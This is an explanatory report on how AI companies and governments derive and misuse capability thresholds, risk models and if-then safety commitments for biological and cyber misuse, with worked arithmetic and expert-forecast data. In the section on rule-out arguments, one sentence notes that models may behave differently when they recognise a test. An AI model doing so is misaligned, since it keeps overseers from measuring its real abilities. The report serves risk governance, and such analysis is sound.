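# How governments and AI companies use published AI risk models and capability thresholds, and how they misapply them

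## What risk models and capability thresholds are, and who uses them

AI risk models and capability thresholds are tools for deciding how much protection an AI system needs. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a company has to strengthen its safeguards or hold the system back. One example is the ability to coach an amateur through making a pathogen. A risk model is an estimate of how likely such an ability is to lead to harm, and how large the harm would be. AI companies write thresholds into their policies and consult them before they release a system. Governments also use these tools, and legislators in Europe and the United States have written them into law.

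Both tools depend on assumptions about who would want to cause harm, what other help that person could find, and how well test results predict what happens outside the test. The estimates often have wide error ranges. When a company uses a threshold or number from researchers to make a release decision, and lawmakers then write it into a statute, the assumptions and error ranges tend to be left out.

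### The chain in one example

A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm with AI, and by which steps. For example, one threat model concerns someone with a basic science education who wants to make a dangerous pathogen. It assumes that this person can get equipment and textbooks but lacks expert advice, which an AI model might supply.

The company then has to identify the ability that would make a model a good enough substitute for the expert, and it sets that ability as a capability threshold. OpenAI's version is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. This wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

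The next step is a test, and the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from a foreign-policy think tank, describes the ideal one. Researchers would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and the AI model, give a control group only the equipment, and see who manages to produce and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators approximate it. They might ask volunteers to do comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism. More often, at least when the primer came out, they asked the model questions about biology and chemistry.

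Answering questions is much easier than guiding a weapons project, so if a model can't answer the questions, the company can argue that it also couldn't guide the project and is therefore below the threshold. This is called a rule-out argument. Answering the questions well is much weaker evidence that a model is above the threshold, because it could answer every one and still be a poor guide in the laboratory. In that case, the company often says that it cannot rule out the danger. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the government-backed International AI Safety Report, recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said this about new models in 2025 and added protections as a precaution.

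Those protections are safeguards, meaning measures that lower the risk from a model. To keep users from getting dangerous help, the company can train the model to refuse, filter its answers, and watch for suspicious requests. It also has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and the model runs on) from theft, because anyone with a copy of them can undo the refusal training.

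### The if-then commitment

A promise connects the verdict to the safeguard. Its standard form is that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or further development until they are. In the pathogen example, once a model can advise a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of success, the safeguards must reliably stop determined users from getting that advice and make terrorists very unlikely to obtain the model's weights.

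Commitments tied to capability thresholds are attractive partly for political reasons. People who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same commitment as people who never expect them, because it requires little until a model reaches the threshold. The commitment also gives engineers a deadline, since a company that expects to reach the threshold in two years knows when its security has to be ready.

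Tests are imperfect, and better prompting can draw more ability out of a model after release, so a careful company leaves a buffer by acting when tests show that a model is getting close to a threshold, rather than waiting for proof that it has reached it. It also matters how firmly a commitment ties specific safeguards to each threshold. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in 2024, named its thresholds but left the company to choose the matching safeguards case by case, so the company was committed to act but not to any particular safeguard.

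### Uplift, marginal risk and risk models

Whether a model is dangerous depends on what people could do without it. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available, so measuring it requires a baseline. Companies have chosen different baselines. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI.

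Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, which can include other AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which reviews the research for governments, notes that some companies state the level of risk they will accept in these terms. The choice of baseline can change whether a model is judged dangerous. For example, a model can give a novice much more help than 2021 tools did, yet add almost no marginal risk if a rival's model already on the market helps at least as much. If every company compares its model with the latest rival, each release can look harmless while the total risk rises. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but a company can't use it to determine whether holding back its own model would make anyone safer.

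A risk model goes further than these comparisons by attaching probabilities and amounts of harm to the steps of a threat model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe one method, which multiplies how often people attempt an attack by the chance that it succeeds and the damage it does. They estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how an AI model's test score should change each number. The output is a claim such as "a model that scores above X gives 90% confidence that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion". Such a claim is useful because it is much easier to prove wrong than a company's prediction of a "significant" increase. If the risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nobody sees one, its builders know they have something to fix.

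### Three kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if their training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts. But compute is a rough proxy for capability, which is itself a rough proxy for risk, so a threshold can miss a small dangerous model and include a large harmless one. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that better algorithms may allow developers to build high-risk systems with less compute than once thought necessary. The brief recommends using compute thresholds only as a first filter to identify models that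 deserve a closer look.

Capability thresholds are more closely related to the harm, but they still don't account for how many people would try to misuse the model, who they would target, or what obstacles they would face.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Other industries have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American rule that aircraft failures which would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI company might promise that its system will not raise the chance of a cyberattack costing X by more than Y percentage points.

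It is hard to estimate an AI system's risk well enough to compare it with a limit. Aviation engineers have long records of failures and understand most of them, while AI developers have very little data or understanding of this kind. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit also has a reason to underestimate it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that society, ideally through regulators, decide how much risk is acceptable. Risk models would then be used to work out which abilities would push a system past that limit. Those abilities would become the capability thresholds that companies mainly rely on for day-to-day decisions.

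This arrangement is sensible, but companies have mostly adopted only the last part of it. Murray and colleagues object that company policies set thresholds for what models can do but not for the risk itself. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that in many cases the policies do not explicitly link a capability to its effects in the world. By contrast, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation decides what risk is acceptable at the planning stage, before it analyses anything. Without that step, a capability threshold may still be in the right place, but outsiders cannot check.

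### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic (2023) announced the first of these policies on 19 September 2023 and credited the idea to ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. Its Responsible Scaling Policy borrowed the scheme of biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Models at the second level might give instructions for weapons, but the instructions would be unreliable or also available through a search engine. Models at the third would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety measures, though later versions changed this commitment. Other companies followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the text archived by AGORA,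 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy that sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. Each also promises to explain how it chose its thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below them. At the same summit 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

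By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. Ten of them came from the original sixteen signatories; the six signatories missing from METR's list include IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung. METR counted what the twelve documents had in common:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
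| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that aim to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

All twelve companies provide for revising their policies, but only seven commit to tests designed to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities. A threshold is of little use if the tests can't detect when a model has crossed it. By July 2026, five large developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from an advocacy group, found that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and truly independent audits.

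California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework containing their own thresholds and to comply with it. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The federal government has kept to voluntary measures. In October 2026, the White House and leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path toward a standard for self-regulation. Anthropic called the commitments in its first policy its "current best guess", and three years later such commitments can have legal consequences.

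### Five kinds of misapplication

In this report, misapplying a model or threshold means using it to draw a conclusion that its assumptions, domain or precision do not support. The five kinds of misapplication below are this report's own categories, and a single decision can involve several of them.

A capability threshold is a proxy for risk, but people treat it as the risk itself. Depending on its setting, a model may be fairly safe above the threshold or unsafe below it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that the same capability can pose a manageable risk in one context and an intolerable risk in another, depending on the defences and attackers at the time. A model that finds software flaws is less worrying when only vetted security teams can use it than when anyone can download it.

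People keep repeating a conclusion after the assumption behind it has gone out of date. In September 2024, the Carnegie Endowment primer said that even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. Within a year, three leading developers could no longer rule out that their models might help someone make a biological weapon. The primer was reasonable when it appeared, but anyone who cites it as a description of the technology today is misusing it.

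One mistake is to apply a test result outside the domain where the testers obtained it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that evaluations fail to capture risks from new domains and novel tasks, because test conditions differ from real use. A high score on written biology questions is evidence of how well a model answers such questions. Applying that result to laboratory work requires a further argument, which press releases and policy briefs often omit.

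One misuse is to reduce a range to a single number, or to a yes or no. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval at each step, then combine these into a spread of possible outcomes. In an invented example, the most likely yearly damage is $300 million, the 90% interval runs from $20 million to $4 billion, and the limit is $1 billion. An official who hears only "$300 million, under the limit" misses the most important finding, that the damage could quite possibly exceed the limit. Reporting an uncertain test result as "threshold not reached" hides the uncertainty in the same way.

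When a company rewords a threshold just as its models reach it, "below the threshold" no longer means what readers of the old policy took it to mean. Such a change isn't wrong in itself. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, and a company may well discover that it was tracking the wrong capability. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or avoiding a commitment. It helps to know whether the company gave its reasons before or after it saw the test results.

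## How a threat model is turned into a threshold

Turning a threat model into a capability threshold is mostly multiplication. An analyst picks a few scenarios to represent the many ways people could misuse a model, splits each one into steps, and estimates how much harm the scenario would cause without AI. The analyst then estimates how much more harm it would cause if attackers had a model of a given ability, and adds up the extra harm across all the scenarios. If somebody has set a limit on extra harm, the capability threshold belongs at the ability where the total reaches that limit.

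Companies have mostly not set their thresholds this way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes existing thresholds as ad hoc, with little justification. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, but seldom how likely that harm was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model, or society may have strengthened its defences. The most complete public derivations of thresholds come from researchers outside the companies.

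### The arithmetic

For one scenario, the formula is:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The extra harm from AI is this product with AI minus the same product without it. A model can raise any of the three terms by helping people attack more often, succeed more often, or do more damage when they succeed.

Here is an invented example. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of online extortion. Two per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. With an AI model they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, which comes to $45 million, so the model has added $25 million. But nobody knows that the success rate will be 3%. If it could be anywhere from 2% to 6%, the added harm could be anywhere from $10 million to $70 million:

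| Case (invented) | Attempts | Success rate | Expected yearly harm | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2% | $20m | – |
| With AI, low estimate | 1,500 | 2% | $30m | $10m |
| With AI, central estimate | 1,500 | 3% | $45m | $25m |
| With AI, high estimate | 1,500 | 6% | $90m | $70m |

The success rate varies by a factor of three, but the added harm varies by a factor of seven, because subtracting the baseline lowers every row by the same $20 million without reducing the uncertainty.

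Most attacks have several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. The chance of success is then the product of the chances for each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance that an attacker completes that step, given that they have completed all the earlier ones. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled enough to complete both steps of a two-step attack, and the other half would fail at either. Each step on its own has a 50% success rate, and multiplying those two rates gives 25%. The correct figure is 50%, because every attacker who completes the first step also completes the second.

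The 2% in the extortion example might come from three steps with success rates of 50%, 40% and 10%. An AI model that raises the 50% to 75% would raise the overall chance to 3%, and even making that step certain would raise it only to 4%. Tripling the chance at the hardest step, from 10% to 30%, would raise the overall chance to 6%. So a good threshold describes help with the steps where attackers usually fail.

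The product rule understates the risk if an attacker has several routes through a step and the analyst models only one. If two independent routes each work 20% of the time and the attacker can try both, the chance of getting through the step is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36%.

### Two uses for a limit on risk

These sums give an estimate of harm, and turning that estimate into a threshold requires a limit. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two uses of such a limit. In the first, a company applies it directly, by estimating the risk from a planned release and adding safeguards until the estimate falls below the limit. This is the usual practice in other industries. Many of them set two limits, and an operator whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

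A company or regulator can also use the limit to set a capability threshold in advance. Suppose a regulator allows the extortion model to add $40 million of harm a year. Total harm can then reach $60 million, which corresponds to a 4% success rate across 1,500 attempts. The analyst asks experts what a model would have to be able to do before attackers succeeded 4% of the time, and their answer becomes the capability threshold. The company then only has to test for that capability.

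But the 4% threshold depends on the attackers as well as the model. If AI draws more people into extortion and attempts rise to 2,000, a 3% success rate would cause $60 million in total harm. Testing the model would not reveal the rise in attempts, so the company could truthfully report that its model was below the threshold even though the harm was above the limit.

Koessler and colleagues recommend both uses together, partly because a direct estimate can show that a capability threshold is outdated or misplaced. They would use a risk limit to inform decisions, but not to settle them, while risk estimates remain so unreliable. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk, yet keep it because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. That flexibility is sensible, but outsiders would have trouble judging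 whether the company's reasons were good or just convenient.

A limit also has a scope, which people can easily lose when they copy the number. The American space-launch industry used to have a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. It later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Anyone who applied the combined figure to each hazard separately would allow about three times the intended risk. An AI company could make the same mistake by splitting misuse into narrow scenarios and comparing each one with the full limit. The period covered matters too, because a limit on harm within twelve months would leave out a weapons project that takes several years.

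### Nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has turned the derivation into a procedure. Murray and colleagues set out its six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, and keep a representative set.
2. Describe each scenario with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success, and the damage per success.
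3. Estimate these factors for attackers who get little or no help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of a model's ability, such as its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Draw many random values from the experts' ranges and run them through the formula, which gives a spread of possible harms. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo simulation.

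*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by top state agencies. Its indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 tasks based on real software flaws. The experts imagined a model that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones, then estimated each factor, with a range, for attackers who had that model. They answered again after a group discussion.

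Making these estimates takes a lot of expert time. A single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, required 50 sets of estimates from each person. Only nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part, so the researchers had human estimates for that scenario only. To cover all nine scenarios, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five fictional experts with different backgrounds, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

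In the ransomware scenario, where the two groups could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. These quantities are multiplied together, so someone who was 70% too low on attackers, attempts and damage would get a total about 1/37 of the correct figure. In the study itself, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raised the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

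Nobody can say whether the human or the simulated estimates were more accurate, because there are no outcomes to check them against. The humans also made mistakes: one estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently having ignored the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Still, Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated estimates may be too low throughout, and eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates to correct them.

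With the best models of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing, and fell in the other two, top-level espionage and ransomware against large companies. One reason the simulated experts gave for the fall was that AI gets in the way of skilled attackers. The fall may also come from the shape of their estimates. The baseline estimates had long upper tails, meaning a small chance of very large losses, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Cutting off the tail lowers the average even if nothing about the attack has changed. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that experts can find out where they disagree.

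Indicators also lose their value as models improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 55% and 60% later that year. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% and rejected the benchmark as an indicator. When models solve nearly every task, the score can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one, so a risk model tied to it stops being useful.

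### A number for cyberattacks and none for biology

Anterola and colleagues set out to derive minimum thresholds that every company could share. They derived one for cyberattacks, which would require a company to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network using at most 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). No model had done this before 2026. In April of that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did it in two of ten tries, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did it in six of ten.

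They also estimated the harm, starting from a global cybercrime cost of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. Their benchmark was $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53. To keep the added harm below that, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access gives them.

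Anterola and colleagues justify this threshold by the jump from never completing the simulated attack to sometimes completing it, and say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. Citing it as a threshold derived from expected harm would therefore be a mistake. They acknowledge that they chose most of the inputs to the harm estimate themselves, fitted the scenario figures to add up to $500 billion, cite no source for how much each kind of restricted access reduces harm, and set the benefits of AI for defenders at zero. They also acknowledge that the $1 billion in SB 53 refers to a single incident, while their $68 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, so comparing the two does not show that any one attack would reach the legal trigger.

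The harm model does support the coarser conclusion that public access to such an AI model adds more than $1 billion a year in harm. This holds even at the bottom of the range for the cost of cybercrime, or if defenders cancel out all the added phishing, email fraud and common malware, which would still leave about $18 billion. But these checks vary only some of the inputs, and the others are guesses too.

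The threshold also has a statistical weakness. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. A model with a 5% chance of success per try would cross the threshold 40% of the time with ten tries and about 79% of the time with thirty. Their rule that testers must fix the number of tries in advance is therefore very important.

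For biology, they use the same formula but choose not to put numbers in it. Cyber analysts can check their estimates against breach reports, records of software flaws and simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that biology analysts have no frequency, success rate or typical death toll to check against. They also have no single test that covers the whole chain of steps, still has room for higher scores, and has been validated by several companies.

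The product rule makes this gap serious. AI has helped most with the steps that depend on information, which are also the steps that existing tests mostly measure. Gains there add little to the overall chance of success while the physical and hands-on steps remain hard. Anterola and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because automated laboratories and biological design tools are lowering the physical barriers, and because an attacker may have several routes through some steps. They say a threshold would need expert estimates, with ranges, of how much AI helps at each of the hard steps. Until someone collects those estimates, it seems right not to give a number for a rule that companies would have to obey.

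### Estimates of epidemic risk

People who have to make decisions in the meantime may still want a rough estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives one for a narrow scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. Its proposed capability threshold would be met if both a controlled trial found that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

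Righetti estimates that if a model crossed this threshold without added safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. The report treats that amount as the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's framework, which completes the derivation of a limit from an ability and the harm it could cause.

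The ranges are wide, however. The 90% interval for yearly deaths with AI (1,200 to 305,000) overlaps heavily with the interval without AI (146 to 35,000). Eleven reviewers also made their own estimates. Six were subject experts and five were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Their median for deaths with AI was 8,000. At Righetti's value per life, that makes the added harm about $50 billion, or half the limit. So whether this ability reaches the limit depends on whose median one uses.

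A larger survey asked about epidemics from any human cause. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered as follows:

| Situation | Chance in the year |
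|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove almost 90% of the added risk, but companies control only some of them. The experts were asked to assume that companies kept their models' weights private and blocked jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its refusal training), and that the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A company that cited the 0.4% as the effect of its own safeguards would misuse the survey.

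Most of the experts expected AI to reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts' estimate of a 1.5% yearly risk answered a hypothetical, and they may not give the same estimate now. Someone who sees AI pass a test years early may decide that the test was easier, or less relevant to real attacks, than it had seemed.

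The institute's next survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), is consistent with this. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, although the survey took place after the virology result. The comparison is loose because the survey had different respondents and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak.

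This time the forecasters also predicted the outcome of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks, and they erred in the other direction, overestimating how many would succeed with AI. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Of the novices with only the internet, 6.6% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median forecast for an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. Virologists had been furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group, compared with 16% among superforecasters. The groups were small, but the result raises doubts about any method that relies on specialists to translate test scores into real-world harm.

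The medians don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. Before they saw the trial results, a quarter of them put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

### How three companies word their cyber thresholds

The companies' own thresholds contain none of these numbers. Anterola and colleagues collected the wording for cyberattacks:

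| Company and level | What the model would have to do | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | None |
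| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold; it had earlier named the category but left the threshold undefined | – |

OpenAI's wording describes what a model can do, so a tester can check for it without knowing how criminals behave. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's wording describes a result in the world, so someone has to estimate expected harm and decide what counts as severe. A model could therefore be High under OpenAI's policy and below the threshold under Google DeepMind's, even if both companies applied their policies honestly.

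Automation is a questionable threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that AI might greatly boost human attackers before it automates their work. The harm models support this objection. Anterola and colleagues attribute 73% of their $68 billion to phishing, email fraud and common malware, and SaferAI's models also showed the largest increase for phishing. Criminals can do all of these without automating whole attacks on hardened targets. The 73% is uncertain, since it follows from how the researchers divided up the baseline, and OpenAI may reasonably want its framework to focus on catastrophes. Even so, a model rated below High may still add substantially to cybercrime.

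Comparing companies' verdicts also requires checking which version of its framework each company was using. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, added a new kind of threshold, the "tracked capability level", in certain domains. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. Later that month it was rewriting the framework that defines Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

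### The dispute over baselines

Two companies could agree on the wording, the attackers and the limit, and still reach opposite verdicts because they measure added harm from different baselines. In the extortion example, the limit on added harm might be $10 million a year. Harm might be $20 million a year without AI and $40 million with a rival's model already on the market, and the new model would raise it to $45 million. The new model fails if it is compared with a world without AI, because it adds $25 million, but passes if it is compared with the current market, because it adds $5 million. Under the market baseline, five companies could each add $5 million in turn, raising harm by $25 million, without any release exceeding the limit.

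For harms that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer a limit on the increase in risk to a limit on the total risk. But they point out that nobody has settled what the increase should be measured from. The baseline might include current AI systems or leave them out. If it includes them, it might count only competitors' models or also the company's own earlier ones. Counting its own models would let a company raise its baseline with every release. If the baseline also counted models that competitors are likely to release soon, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

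OpenAI takes other developers' behaviour into account when it assesses marginal risk, while Google DeepMind uses a fixed baseline of a world without generative AI. A company could publish the added harm measured against both kinds of baseline, so that readers could see how much its conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

It should also give the increase in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The epidemic survey's move from 0.3% to 1.5% is both a fivefold increase and an increase of 1.2 percentage points, and the two descriptions leave very different impressions.

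A baseline without AI becomes harder to observe as more attackers use AI. Murray and colleagues could still use statistics from the previous two or three years, before most attackers had taken up AI. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of cybercrime costs published in 2026, which may already include some costs from AI-assisted attacks. Analysts will increasingly have to reconstruct this baseline rather than observe it.

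### Measuring ability or estimating risk

The case for relying on capability thresholds is strong because risk estimates can go wrong in so many ways. A company can test what a model does before release, and an outside laboratory can repeat the test. Koessler and colleagues consider the results of such tests much less uncertain than risk estimates. They add that a calculation can make a conveniently low estimate look more credible than it is.

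SaferAI's researchers reply that an ability can be easy to measure and still be the wrong basis for a decision. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, but companies treat them as the output. Without an estimate of risk, nobody can work out how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. A company that sets a capability threshold also accepts whatever risk lies just below it, even if it never estimated that risk. It may unknowingly accept far more risk from one ability than from another. Estimating the risks in deaths or dollars would at least let it compare them.

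This reply seems right to me about where thresholds should come from, but it doesn't make the estimates any more reliable.

Risk estimates can be made harder to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor, so that no single assessor can control the overall estimate. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand.

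Touzet and colleagues also looked at how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations handle risk. All five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable outcomes. AI developers can't yet give such strong guarantees, so they would have to rely more on risk estimates than nuclear plants do.

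## How a test result becomes a verdict on biological and cyber risk

A company that has set a threshold must still judge whether a particular model has reached it, because no test measures this directly. In May 2025, Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was the ability to give significant help to people with a basic scientific or technical education who wanted to make, acquire or use such a weapon, if they had funding and up to a year to work. Testers run smaller, safer experiments and infer from the results whether a model could give that much help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety lists the thresholds of the Forum's member companies and notes that all of them use a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which leaves each company to judge how much help is too much. The brief advises companies to combine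 several tests, but says that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### What each kind of test can support

Companies rely mainly on four kinds of test. Question sets test a model's knowledge. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how good that help is. In an uplift trial, testers give one group the model and a control group other tools, usually just the internet, then compare the groups' work. To test hacking ability, testers let the model attack a simulated computer network.

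| Test | What a high score supports | What a low score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model knows the answers, or saw them in training | The model lacks knowledge that the dangerous task requires |
| Expert red-teaming | A skilled questioner can get dangerous help | These experts found none in the time they had |
| Uplift trial | People like the participants did better at this task with the model | Any gain is probably smaller than the top of the confidence interval |
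| Simulated network | The model can carry out a long attack on a network like this one | The model can't do so reliably with the tools and budget it had |

An alarming transcript from an expert red-teamer's session doesn't show that a novice would get the same help, because the expert knows what to ask and notices wrong answers, while a novice may do neither.

Simulated networks come closer to the real task, because the model has to carry out the attack instead of describing it. But Anterola and colleagues treat the 32-step network behind their proposed cyber threshold as a proxy, not an estimate of success against real companies. One reason is that the model always starts from the same entry point, whereas a real intruder has to find one. Evaluators also need many attempts before they can trust a low score, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all of its first ten tries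 35% of the time.

### Why rule-out arguments stop working

A rule-out argument concludes that a model can't do a dangerous task because it fails an easier one. The argument is sound if the dangerous task requires the easier one and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low score can be misleading.

Testers learn much less when a model passes than when it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass their question set 95% of the time, and a harmless one 40% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 37%. Now suppose that a few years later, harmless models also pass 95% of the time. Almost every model then passes, and a pass leaves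 the estimate at 20%.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). After that, a company could no longer argue that its best model lacked the knowledge to help. But the scores didn't establish that the model was above the threshold, because they didn't show that a novice could use this knowledge in a laboratory.

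One response is to write harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI introduced in November 2026. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have seen the answers in training. In another, an outside company measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own, using harmless organisms.

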